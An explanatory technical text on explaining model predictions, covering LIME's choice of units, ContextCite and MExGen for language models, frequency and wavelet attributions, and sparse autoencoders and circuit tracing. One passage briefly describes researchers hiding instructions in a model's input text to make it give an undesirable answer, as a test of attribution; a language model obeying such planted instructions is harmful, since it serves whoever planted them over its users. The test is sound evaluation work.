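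The weights depend on the ranges only through two ratios and two averages, so different ranges can produce the same weights. Sokol and Flach show this by cutting up a small artificial dataset in two ways. The first ignores the model's predictions and gives counts $(w_{11}, w_{10}, w_{01})$ of 4, 4 and 8. The second follows the predictions and gives 5, 5 and 10 after the researchers add six points. In both cases $r_1 = 1/2$ and $r_2 = 1/3$. If the averages also agree, say $\bar{y}_1 = 0.7$ and $\bar{y}_2 = 0.5$, both explanations have weights of 0.54 and 0.32.

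The two explanations would have different ranges in their labels, but a reader couldn't tell from the weights that one set of ranges fits the model better. Someone could also exploit this dependence by adding or moving sampled rows until a sensitive feature gets a small weight, while keeping ranges that look reasonable.

If the surrogate has an intercept, the overall average prediction matters too. Rows outside both ranges can then affect the weights as well as the intercept, because both come from the same set of equations, so Sokol and Flach's claim that these rows can affect only the intercept is not quite right. If all four cells contain equally many rows, raising the predictions for the rows outside both ranges by 0.2 lowers both weights by 0.1. Those rows are part of what the surrogate compares the explained case with, like the low-sugar and high-sugar products above.

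Sokol and Flach also conclude that using more than three ranges per feature may bring no benefit. One range contains the explained value, and the surrogate can't distinguish between the others. Splitting "80 g or more" into two ranges changes no mask entries, although it may change which values LIME draws when it turns a 0 back into a number.

### Letting a decision tree choose the ranges

By default, LIME cuts features at their quartiles, so each range contains a quarter of the data. These cuts don't depend on the model. If the model's output jumps at 62 g of sugar, a range from 40 to 80 g groups together products with different outputs. A decision tree can place the cuts where the outputs change.

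Sokol and Flach compared the two approaches on four datasets, two with classes to predict (types of wine and breast cancer diagnoses) and two with numbers (Boston house prices and the progression of diabetes). They measured how mixed the outcomes were within each region of the data. For classes they used the Gini impurity,

$$\sum_c p_c(1 - p_c),$$

where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the region. A region with only one class scores 0, and one with an 80–20 split scores 0.32. For numbers they used the average squared distance from the region's mean. They made cuts both for the whole dataset and separately for the neighbourhood of each row.

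On all four datasets, trees produced similarly uniform regions with far fewer of them. For the two datasets with numerical outcomes, Sokol and Flach report how many regions a tree needed to do better than quartile cuts before binarisation:

| Dataset | Area covered by the cuts | Regions from quartiles | Regions a tree needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Whole dataset | 441 | 80 |
| House prices | Neighbourhood of one row | 337 | 64 |
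| Diabetes | Whole dataset | 428 | 224 |
| Diabetes | Neighbourhood of one row | 245 | 112 |

The diabetes dataset has only 442 rows, so most of the 428 quartile regions are uniform simply because they contain a single patient. The tree's 224 regions contain about two patients each, so they are hardly a readable summary of the data. The house-price result is more encouraging, because each of the tree's regions contains about six of the dataset's 506 rows.

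The comparison also favours trees, because a tree is built to make its regions uniform and Sokol and Flach scored the trees on the same rows they had used to build them. The results are good evidence that quartiles waste regions, but they don't measure how faithfully either approach would explain a particular model, because Sokol and Flach used the actual outcomes instead of a black box's predictions.

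Tree regions don't work well as separate on/off features, because a region such as "sugar above 62 g and fat below 5 g" gives sugar no weight of its own. Sokol and Flach therefore recommend also using the tree as the surrogate. In *LIMEtree*, they note that a tree can learn the units for a table while it learns to imitate the model. The reader then follows a path of conditions instead of adding up weights, and the path can include interactions that a linear surrogate would miss.

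The cut that best fits the model may not suit the reader. A nutritionist may find a limit from official guidelines more useful than a cut at 61.7 g, even if the regions become less uniform. Sokol and Flach also allow a unit to combine ranges that aren't next to each other. For example, a doctor might want a single unit for blood pressure that is either dangerously low or dangerously high.

### Tokens, words, phrases and sentences

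Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. An explanation in terms of tokens stays close to the model's input, but few readers think in fragments. Whole words are the obvious alternative, but treating a text as an unordered collection of words ignores how they combine. Sokol and Flach therefore suggest also using groups of neighbouring words as units.

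Suppose a review calls a film "not good", and a classifier gives it a probability of 0.1 of being positive. Without "not" the probability is 0.9, without "good" it is 0.3, and without either it is 0.5. If all four versions count equally, a linear surrogate gives "not" a weight of −0.5 and "good" a weight of +0.1. Deleting "good" from this review raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, so its positive weight would mislead a reader about its effect here. As a single unit, "not good" gets a weight of −0.4, which describes the phrase correctly but doesn't show how each word contributed. Merging the dog's head and body involved the same trade-off.

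A program can find phrases by analysing grammar. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that starts from a parse tree, a diagram of which words depend on which. The algorithm splits the tree into branches until no phrase exceeds a maximum length, then joins some of the short phrases back together. It can also skip punctuation and fixed parts of a prompt, such as the label "Context:".

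Sentences are longer than words but usually make sense by themselves. They can show which part of a report a model relied on, but they are too coarse to show whether the model reacted to a name or a date in the same sentence.

Some properties of a text, such as formality, don't belong to any of these units. A classifier may respond to formality just as the "retro" classifier responds to sepia. No single word contains the formality of a letter, so an explanation would have to spread its effect over many words.

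### Does deleted text need a fill?

Sokol and Flach consider text easier than images because one can remove a word without replacing it. They add that this is more a property of the classifier than of the units.

But a model that can process a damaged text won't necessarily process it normally. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, LIME by default chooses the number of units to remove uniformly at random, from one to all of them, so an altered text loses about half its words on average. "The acting was superb but the plot made no sense" could become "acting superb the made sense". Complete reviews may include very little text like this, so the output of a model trained on them could reflect the broken grammar. Similarly, an image network labelled some of LIME's greyed-out photographs "jigsaw puzzle".

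Deletion also changes the length of the text. Suppose a spam filter's score rises by 0.01 for every word in a message, whatever the word is. An explanation made by deleting words would give each word a weight of 0.01, and these weights would appear to reflect the words' meanings. If each word were replaced with a placeholder instead, the length would stay the same and all the weights would be zero.

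Placeholders also have drawbacks. Monteiro Paes and colleagues let a mask symbol or text from another language model replace the removed text. A mask symbol is normal input only for models that encountered it in training. A language model writes more natural text, but it may restore what was removed. If "Paris" is removed from "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, France", the language model will probably put it back, and the word will look unimportant. Inpainters cause the same problem when they paint a hidden object back into a photograph.

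Deleting text avoids having to choose a replacement, but the model's response may not be due only to the missing information. This problem is greatest for single words, because removing one can make its sentence ungrammatical. Deleting a whole sentence leaves the others grammatical, although a "he" or "this" may no longer refer to anything.

### Explaining answers based on long texts

For long texts, the choice of unit also affects how much computation an explanation takes. Someone who asks a language model about a report thousands of words long may want to know which parts led to the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME's approach to this problem, usually with sentences as units.

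ContextCite first has the model generate an answer from the full text. It then repeatedly deletes sentences at random, keeping each with a probability of one half, and calculates how likely the model is to give the same answer from the remaining text, so the model doesn't have to generate a new answer each time. To explain one statement in a longer answer, ContextCite uses the probability of that statement given the part of the answer before it.

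Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to predict with a sum of weights. ContextCite therefore converts each probability $p$ into log-odds,

$$\log\frac{p}{1 - p},$$

which have no such limits. A probability of 50% becomes 0 and one of 90% becomes about 2.2, so a sentence with a weight of 2.2 can raise the answer's probability from 50% to 90%. ContextCite then fits a linear surrogate with lasso, which sets most of the weights to zero.

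With lasso, a few queries can be enough. In one example about Antarctic weather, the text had 98 sentences and ContextCite used 32 altered versions. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but lasso worked here because only two sentences mattered much for the answer and their effects on the log-odds were nearly additive. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that statements often depend on a handful of sentences, even in long texts. An answer that draws a little on every paragraph would need more queries.

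The ContextCite paper tested the method on question answering and news summaries with two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test removed the highest-ranked sentences and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Another checked whether the weights correctly ranked the effects of new random deletions. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including the model's attention weights, gradients and removing one sentence at a time. Using 64 to 256 queries could improve the results. Attention weights did nearly as well for Llama but poorly for Phi-3.

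Removing one sentence at a time takes one query per sentence and can miss repeated information. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the answer's log-odds are 4 if at least one is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing either one alone leaves the log-odds at 4, so both sentences score zero. Random deletion removes both in about a quarter of the versions, so each sentence gets a weight of about 2 before lasso shrinks it.

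Both tests delete sentences the same way ContextCite does, so they can't show that deletion is harmless. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call deletion a design choice and mention placeholders as an alternative. In a more independent test, they hid instructions in the text that made the model give an undesirable answer, so they knew the cause in advance. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. This strongly supports sentence-level deletion when a single passage dominates the answer, but weaker causes may be harder to find.

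### Going from sentences to words

Monteiro Paes and colleagues combine units of different sizes in a framework called MExGen. It scores the sentences first, splits only the most important ones into phrases or words, and then scores the resulting mixture. Suppose a text has 20 sentences of 25 words each, and the method needs ten queries per unit. Scoring all 500 words would take 5,000 queries. Scoring the sentences takes 200. Splitting one sentence into words leaves 19 sentences and 25 words, and scoring these 44 units takes another 440 queries, for a total of 640.

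MExGen keeps the number of queries proportional to the number of units. One version, C-LIME, fits a linear surrogate but removes only a few units at a time, which also keeps the altered texts close to the original. Another, L-SHAP, approximates Shapley values by removing each unit together with its near neighbours. This saves queries but can miss an interaction between sentences at opposite ends of a document.

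ContextCite needs the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model may not provide. MExGen can also work with the model's output text alone. It runs the model on each altered input and measures how similar the new answer is to the original one.

To test the explanations, the researchers altered the highest-ranked parts, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's default for text, which groups tokens into clusters and gives every token in a cluster the same score. Higher scores are better, and they are comparable only within a row:

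| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | One unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

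C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in every row, although PartitionSHAP could make at least as many queries. The advantage is large for DistilBart and small for the other two models. The methods calculate scores differently and use different units, so the table doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from using sentences and phrases. The largest of these models has 20 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much larger ones.

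Readers didn't clearly prefer finer units either. In a study with 88 machine-learning practitioners, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no significant difference in preference between explanations that used only sentences and those that also included phrases. The participants judged summaries of news articles, where a sentence may already be precise enough.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen to three newer language models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, that answer questions about short passages. It scores the sentences with L-SHAP and then splits only the top-ranked one into words. This is efficient if one sentence contains the answer. If the model has to combine a name from one sentence with a date from another, the explanation will show individual words from only one of those sentences. Splitting the two or three highest-ranked sentences would make this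 less likely but require more queries.

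## When does rewriting a signal, for example as frequencies, explain a model better?

A LIME mask records only which units are present, so LIME needs a surrogate model and a fill for the absent ones. A change of basis keeps all the information, so one can explain the same network in new terms without a surrogate. For example, the Fourier transform rewrites a sound recording, a list of air-pressure values over time, as a sum of waves of different frequencies.

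### The same model with different inputs

Call the transformation $T$, so that $z = T(x)$ and $x = T^{-1}(z)$. Placing the inverse in front of a network $f$ gives a network that takes $z$ as its input:

$$g(z) = f(T^{-1}(z)).$$

Its output is the same as that of $f$ for every signal, and any attribution method can treat $g$ as an ordinary network. One simple method, gradient times input, multiplies each input value by its gradient. By the chain rule, component $z_j$ gets

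$$A_j = z_j \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial z_j}.$$

Take an input of two values, $x = (3, 1)$, and the model $f = x_1 - x_2$, whose output is 2. The gradients are 1 and −1, so the attributions are 3 and −1. Now describe the input by

$$z_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

In these terms the model is $\sqrt2\,z_2$, and the attributions are 0 and 2. Both pairs of attributions add up to 2, but only the new pair makes it obvious that the model uses just the difference between the two values.

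A different model can reverse the result. If $f = x_1$, the original attributions are 3 and 0, and the new ones are 2 and 1. The change of basis makes this explanation worse because it spreads one input over two components.

The sum of gradient times input stays the same under any linear transformation, but can change under a non-linear one. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, use integrated gradients instead. They prove that integrated gradients still add up to the full change in output under any transformation that is differentiable and has a differentiable inverse. Their version also handles the complex numbers that the Fourier transform produces.

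### Finding frequencies in a time series

A single moment in a recording often means little, for example when a network distinguishes slow oscillations from fast ones and it doesn't matter when the peaks occur. Kechris and colleagues built such a network by hand, with one filter for frequencies below 2.5 Hz (cycles per second) and another for those above. For signals of 1 Hz and 4 Hz, integrated gradients over time highlighted points at regular intervals, which revealed little about the filters. Integrated gradients over frequencies highlighted the 1 Hz component in one signal and the 4 Hz component in the other. The researchers had chosen the filters, so they knew that the frequency explanation matched the network's mechanism.

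Networks trained on data are harder to check. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) add a step that converts the signal to frequencies and back before it enters a trained network. They mostly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the network's output among the neurons of each layer in turn, back to the input. One further step divides it among the frequencies without changing the total.

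They tested this on artificial signals whose labels depended on which of four frequencies were present. The network was 99.9% accurate, so it had almost certainly learned to use those frequencies. LRP scored 0.94, where 1 means that all the positive relevance fell on the right frequencies. Strong noise lowered the score to 0.80. Cutting each noise-free signal into ten time windows lowered it to 0.36, because short windows can't separate neighbouring frequencies. The frequencies in each signal didn't change over time, so the windows had no benefit to offset this.

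Vielhaben and colleagues then deliberately introduced a flaw into a network that recognises spoken digits, using AudioMNIST recordings. They added pink noise, a hiss that is strongest at low frequencies, only to the training recordings of "zero". The trained network labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero", whatever the digit. In the time domain, the only visible sign was some relevance in the silence before and after the word. In the frequency domain, the relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where there is noise but hardly any speech. The 98% figure proves that the network used the noise, but the frequency explanation would have given a good clue to someone who didn't know about it.

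Their heartbeat classifier is a less certain case. The signal's mean was the most relevant component for 44.3% of the recordings. The researchers mistakenly call this a majority and conclude that the classifier often relies on the mean instead of the features that cardiologists use. Adding a constant to a recording would test this directly, since it changes the mean but not the shape of the heartbeat.

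### Matching the domain to the data

*Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) applies nine attribution methods in up to five domains. One domain replaces each value with its change from the previous value, so 5, 5, 5, 8 becomes 5, 0, 0, 3. This suits heartbeat signals because their flat stretches become zeros, which many attribution methods treat as the absence of a feature.

To measure faithfulness, they set every value with a non-negligible attribution to zero and counted how often the predicted label changed. They also scored sparsity from 0, when all values have equal attribution, to 1, when a single value has all the attribution. The table gives their results for integrated gradients on a ResNet, with sparsity in brackets. They left out the sparsity when fewer than half of the labels changed.

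| Dataset | Time | Frequency | Time and frequency | Changes between values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (engine noise) | 51% (0.58) | 98% (0.90) | 90% (0.83) | 51% (0.43) |
| AudioMNIST (spoken digits) | 88% (0.87) | 96% (0.86) | 75% (0.93) | 90% (0.88) |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 5% | 54% (0.76) | not tested | 100% (0.80) |
| ElectricDevices (power use) | 100% (0.67) | 98% (0.54) | not tested | 99% (0.64) |

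Frequency explanations were much better for engine noise, but for power use they were less sparse and no more faithful. In the time domain, nearly every method scored about 51% on engine noise, and that score may not measure the explanations at all. The engine-noise dataset, FordA, has only two classes, so if the network gives every blanked-out recording the same label, about half of the labels will change regardless of which values the method chose.

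Scores from different domains are also hard to compare. Setting one frequency to zero alters the whole recording, while setting one moment to zero alters only that moment, and Vielhaben and colleagues warn that the resulting artefacts may affect the network differently. Measures of sparsity can also depend on the number of components. In Vielhaben and colleagues' tests, the entropy of plain gradients, a measure of how spread out they are, rose from 7.66 for frequencies to 9.96 for time and frequency. This was because the same pattern appeared in each of ten time windows, which by itself adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, and not because the gradients were less focused. Rezaei and Liu's score corrects for length, but they assume that people find sparser explanations easier to understand and didn't test this with users.

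Other methods hide frequencies instead of calculating gradients. *FreqRISE* (2024) masks random sets of frequencies, converts the result back into a time series and records how the network's output changes, so it doesn't need access to the network's internals. According to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026), FreqRISE needs many samples and its maps are often noisy. The later FLEXtime avoids these problems by learning which frequency bands to keep, but it keeps or removes each band for the whole recording. This works poorly for a short bird call in a long recording, where both pitch and timing matter. The 2026 paper's method therefore learns masks over time and frequency together.

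### Wavelets for photographs

A photograph can also be written as a sum of frequencies, but each one extends across the whole picture, so it can't show where the dog is. A wavelet is a pattern that covers only part of the picture, with a position, a size and a direction. A few large wavelets can describe a smooth sky, while sharp edges need many small ones. The discrete wavelet transform has an exact inverse too.

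CartoonX, by Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, looks for the simplest version of a photograph that leaves the network's output nearly unchanged. It gives each wavelet coefficient a mask value between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\text{average change in output} + \lambda \times \text{sum of mask values}.$$

Random noise replaces the coefficients that the mask removes, and it has the same mean and spread as the other coefficients of that size. The explanation therefore still depends on the choice of fill, even though the transformation is exact. The resulting greyscale picture is sharp where the network's output depends on detail and blurred elsewhere. One network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog "diaper", and the simplified picture seems to show a man holding a baby. This plausibly explains the mistake, but it relies on a person's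 interpretation of a blurry picture.

A test on 100 ImageNet photographs kept the highest-ranked coefficients and randomised the rest. CartoonX preserved the network's output with fewer coefficients than the pixel methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. Randomly chosen wavelets did no better than randomly chosen pixels, so the advantage doesn't come from using wavelets alone. A stricter control would keep the largest coefficients without using the network, as image compression does, because these already preserve most of a photograph. CartoonX is also slow, taking 45 seconds for one image compared with half a second for integrated gradients.

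Large blurred areas need few coefficients, so CartoonX can leave them in the picture even when the network doesn't use them. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) introduces a successor, ShearletX, which adds a penalty for keeping such areas and replaces wavelets with shearlets, elongated patterns that fit edges better. The paper also proves that a mask on shearlets can't create new edges in an idealised image with unlimited resolution. A mask on pixels can cut the outline of a dog into a plain wall, for example, and the network might then recognise a dog that was never in the photograph.

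*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) uses the chain rule to compute gradients with respect to wavelet coefficients instead of learning a mask. It scores explanations with the deletion test (lower is better) and with its reverse, insertion, which adds the highest-ranked components to an empty input (higher is better). For integrated gradients on ImageNet, switching from pixels to wavelets raised the insertion score from 0.113 to 0.447 and lowered the deletion score from 0.113 to 0.049. On everyday sounds, wavelets improved the insertion score from 0.267 to 0.436 but worsened the deletion score from 0.047 to 0.260. By these measures, wavelets were clearly better for photographs, but not for sound.

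### Does the sparsity come from the model or from the analyst?

Someone who tries enough bases will eventually find one that makes an explanation short. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (2023), a paper on regression in economics, finds that sparse representations are very rare among randomly rotated versions of the same variables, so a default choice of variables will seldom give a sparse one. The paper therefore treats the choice as a substantive assumption. *timeXplain* (2020) warns that explanations can mislead when their units don't suit the model or the data.

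In the two-value case, we can choose a basis whose first direction is the input, $(3, 1)$, and whose second is the perpendicular direction $(-1, 3)$. The input lies entirely along the first direction, so that direction gets the whole attribution of 2 and the second gets zero. This explanation is as sparse as the one that used the difference, but its sparsity comes from the input, and we learn nothing from it about how the model works. The explanation would be just as sparse for any linear model. With $f = x_1 + x_2$, for example, the first direction would get 4 and the second would get zero.

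Changing the component with zero attribution shows how the two cases differ. When the basis is the sum and the difference, adding to the sum alone turns $(3, 1)$ into, say, $(5, 3)$, and the output of $x_1 - x_2$ stays at 2, as the zero attribution suggests. In the basis built from the input, adding $(-1, 3)$ gives $(2, 4)$ and the output falls to −2, so the model responds strongly to this component even though its attribution is zero.

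To test whether a basis reflects what a real network uses, an analyst could fix the basis in advance, then change the highlighted components and some others by equal amounts in new signals. If it does, the highlighted components should affect the output much more. The analyst could also explain an untrained network on the same signals. If its attributions are just as sparse and fall on the same components, the sparsity probably comes from the data. Comparing the chosen basis with random rotations isn't enough, because a basis that merely suits the data would also beat them.

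Some of the evidence above already meets part of this standard. Vielhaben and colleagues added noise to recordings and saw the label change. Kasmi and colleagues used wavelets to compare an ordinary ResNet with networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to their inputs. The ordinary network relied more on fine detail, as earlier research had found by other means. The choice of wavelets can't explain that difference, since it was the same for all the networks.

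### Splitting music into instruments

Few listeners think about music in frequencies or wavelets. *audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) instead uses sources such as vocals, drums and bass to explain a network that assigns tags such as "rock". A program called Spleeter separates a song into estimated sources, which audioLIME cuts into time segments. LIME then switches these pieces on and off, and audioLIME mixes the ones that are on to make each input for the network. Users can listen to the pieces that LIME gives the largest weights.

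A mixed song doesn't determine the sources that were added to make it. If the signal has a value of 5 at some moment, the voice and guitar might have contributed 3 and 2, or 4 and 1, so Spleeter can only estimate them. If it leaves some of the voice in the guitar track, switching off the vocals removes only part of the singing, and the surrogate may attribute the effect of the remaining singing to the guitar. Haunschmid and colleagues acknowledge that separation can add artefacts and works for only a few types of source. Silence is still a more natural fill than a grey patch, since real songs often lack drums or vocals.

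Haunschmid and colleagues tested audioLIME on 100 songs and two tagging networks by giving each network only the highest-weighted pieces. The networks gave the original tag more often than with SLIME, an earlier method that covers rectangles in a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. In one example, the three top pieces for the tag "female vocalist" were all vocals with a female singer. The researchers conclude that the network has learned the right concept, but the pieces also contain the singer's pitch, the lyrics and any studio effects, and the network could be using any of these. A follow-up, *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020), acknowledges that audioLIME can identify an important source but not which aspect of it matters.

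Praher, Prinz and colleagues tested LIME's explanations of sound more strictly in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021). They altered recordings to make a classifier err, so they knew which parts of the input were potentially responsible for the mistakes. LIME didn't always find those parts, so an explanation that people can listen to may still highlight the wrong sound.

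## Should a network's internals be explained by its own neurons or by learned features?

Besides describing the input by its frequencies or instruments, an explanation of a prediction can describe what happens inside the network between input and output. A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's calculation from such parts.

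Sokol and Flach define the original domain by parameters and data, and strictly speaking, an activation is neither. But a neuron is a fixed set of the network's own weights, so it makes sense to count neurons as part of the original domain. A learned feature belongs to the transformed domain because it is a pattern of activity across many neurons that researchers find by training a separate program. Learned features are unrelated to the features in a table.

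Researchers look for such patterns because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so knowing that it was active tells a reader very little about the input.

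### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of activations. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, represent three features as

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

If only B is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds the results. This gives 1 for B and −0.5 for both A and C, and setting negative values to zero leaves only B. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read as 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Neither neuron stands for a single feature; for example, the second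 is positive for B and negative for C.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the three directions from many examples of the two activations. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list $f$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

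ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training adjusts the directions, the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the constants $b$ to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that keeps the list sparse. In this version every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty almost to zero by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

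Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, such as ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who didn't know which were features and which were neurons rated the features as much more interpretable.

The penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths even when it has found exactly the right directions. If a feature's true strength is 2 and nothing else is active, the SAE minimises $(2 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = 2 - \lambda/2$, or 1.8 when $\lambda = 0.4$. With the same $\lambda$, a feature with a true strength of 0.15 would be set to zero and disappear from the explanation. Newer SAEs use other rules, such as keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features, but these also lose some information.

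Adding back the remainder $x - \hat{x}$ makes the description exact, but whatever the network does with the remainder stays unexplained. A small reconstruction error can also change the network's output a great deal. Suppose the activations are (10, 0.5), the SAE returns (10, 0), and the network's output is 20 times the second activation. The SAE captures 99.75% of the squared length, but the output falls from 10 to 0.

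A real model gets much worse at predicting text when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces one of its layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that did this to GPT-4. Even though the autoencoder had 16 million features, the altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training compute.

The features an SAE finds also depend on how many it is set to learn. A larger SAE may split a broad feature such as "legal text" into narrower ones for contracts and court rulings, and it is not obvious that the network itself uses either set. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some examples because a more specific one activates instead. For instance, a feature for words beginning with "L" might not activate on "London". Someone relying on the feature's label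 would then draw the wrong conclusion from its inactivity.

SAEs have also disappointed in practical use. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, cite 2025 studies by Kantamneni and others and by Wu and others in which supervised methods often outperformed SAEs. These methods use labelled examples, such as true and false statements, to look for a direction that separates them. The commentary *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* adds that different teams got different features from the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to unrelated text.

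Supervised methods can find only what someone has thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might find something unexpected. That is a reason to use SAEs to explore a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to detect a known behaviour. Researchers would also need to experiment on the network itself to show that a surprising feature is part of its calculation.

### Circuits in a replacement model

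An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the next layer computes with them. Researchers describe the steps of a computation as a circuit, a diagram of which parts affect which others. Transformer language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the neurons. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates the MLP's computation and not just the activations.

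Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders for two of Anthropic's models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model. Like LIME's linear model, it is a surrogate, but it approximates the network's intermediate results as well as its final output.

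The largest replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would presumably be higher on easy prompts, so 50% isn't an estimate for ordinary text, but it is still a poor match for a model that is supposed to stand in for another.

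To explain a model's behavior on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt. They also hold fixed the prompt's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and the factors that rescale its activations. The replacement's outputs then match the original's exactly, but they would match with any transcoder, however bad, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Suppose the original computes $x^2$ and the transcoder has learned $2x$. At $x = 3$, the original gives 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so the correction is 3. If $x$ then changes to 4 and the correction stays the same, the original gives 16 but the local replacement gives $8 + 3 = 11$.

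In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The circuit has three main paths to the output, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path passes through features for saying that word's first letter. Because attention is frozen, the circuit shows what information moved between words but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues prune their diagrams, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The pruned diagrams can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

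Researchers tested the circuits by changing a feature's activity in the original model and comparing the effects with the circuit's predictions. The effects generally agreed qualitatively with the predictions, with some deviations. This is much better evidence than the match in outputs because it comes from intervening on the original network.

Such checks are necessary because a transcoder can produce the right output through different steps from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which came out of a one-week research project, tested this on a small logical network whose workings were known. The transcoder replaced multi-step calculations with sums of single-step calculations that gave the same output. For example, a language model might answer a question about Dallas by first retrieving "Texas" and then "Austin". Since a cross-layer feature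 can write directly to later layers, a transcoder could connect Dallas straight to Austin and leave out Texas. The usual sparsity penalties can encourage this, presumably because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two. The project's evidence from real language models is only preliminary.

### Circuits made of the network's own neurons

Arora and colleagues dispute that explanations in terms of neurons must be long, the belief that makes replacement models seem necessary. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on choosing verbs that agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, it should prefer "does" to "do". They ranked the neurons by their contribution to the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the highest-ranked ones, and fixed the activations of all the others at their averages over the data.

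If $m$ is the difference in scores, they define a circuit's faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where "nothing" means that every unit is fixed at its average. If the whole model scores 4.0, nothing scores 0.5 and the circuit scores 3.8, the result is 0.94. They also do the reverse, fixing only the circuit's neurons, which should bring the ratio close to 0. That shows whether the rest of the network can do the task without the circuit.

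Averaged over four types of sentence, about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures, about as well as circuits built from SAE features of MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues attribute the improvement over earlier work to two changes. First, they used the neurons' own activations, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, in which a further matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Second, they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the network's non-linear steps as linear for the given input and needs one gradient calculation instead of ten.

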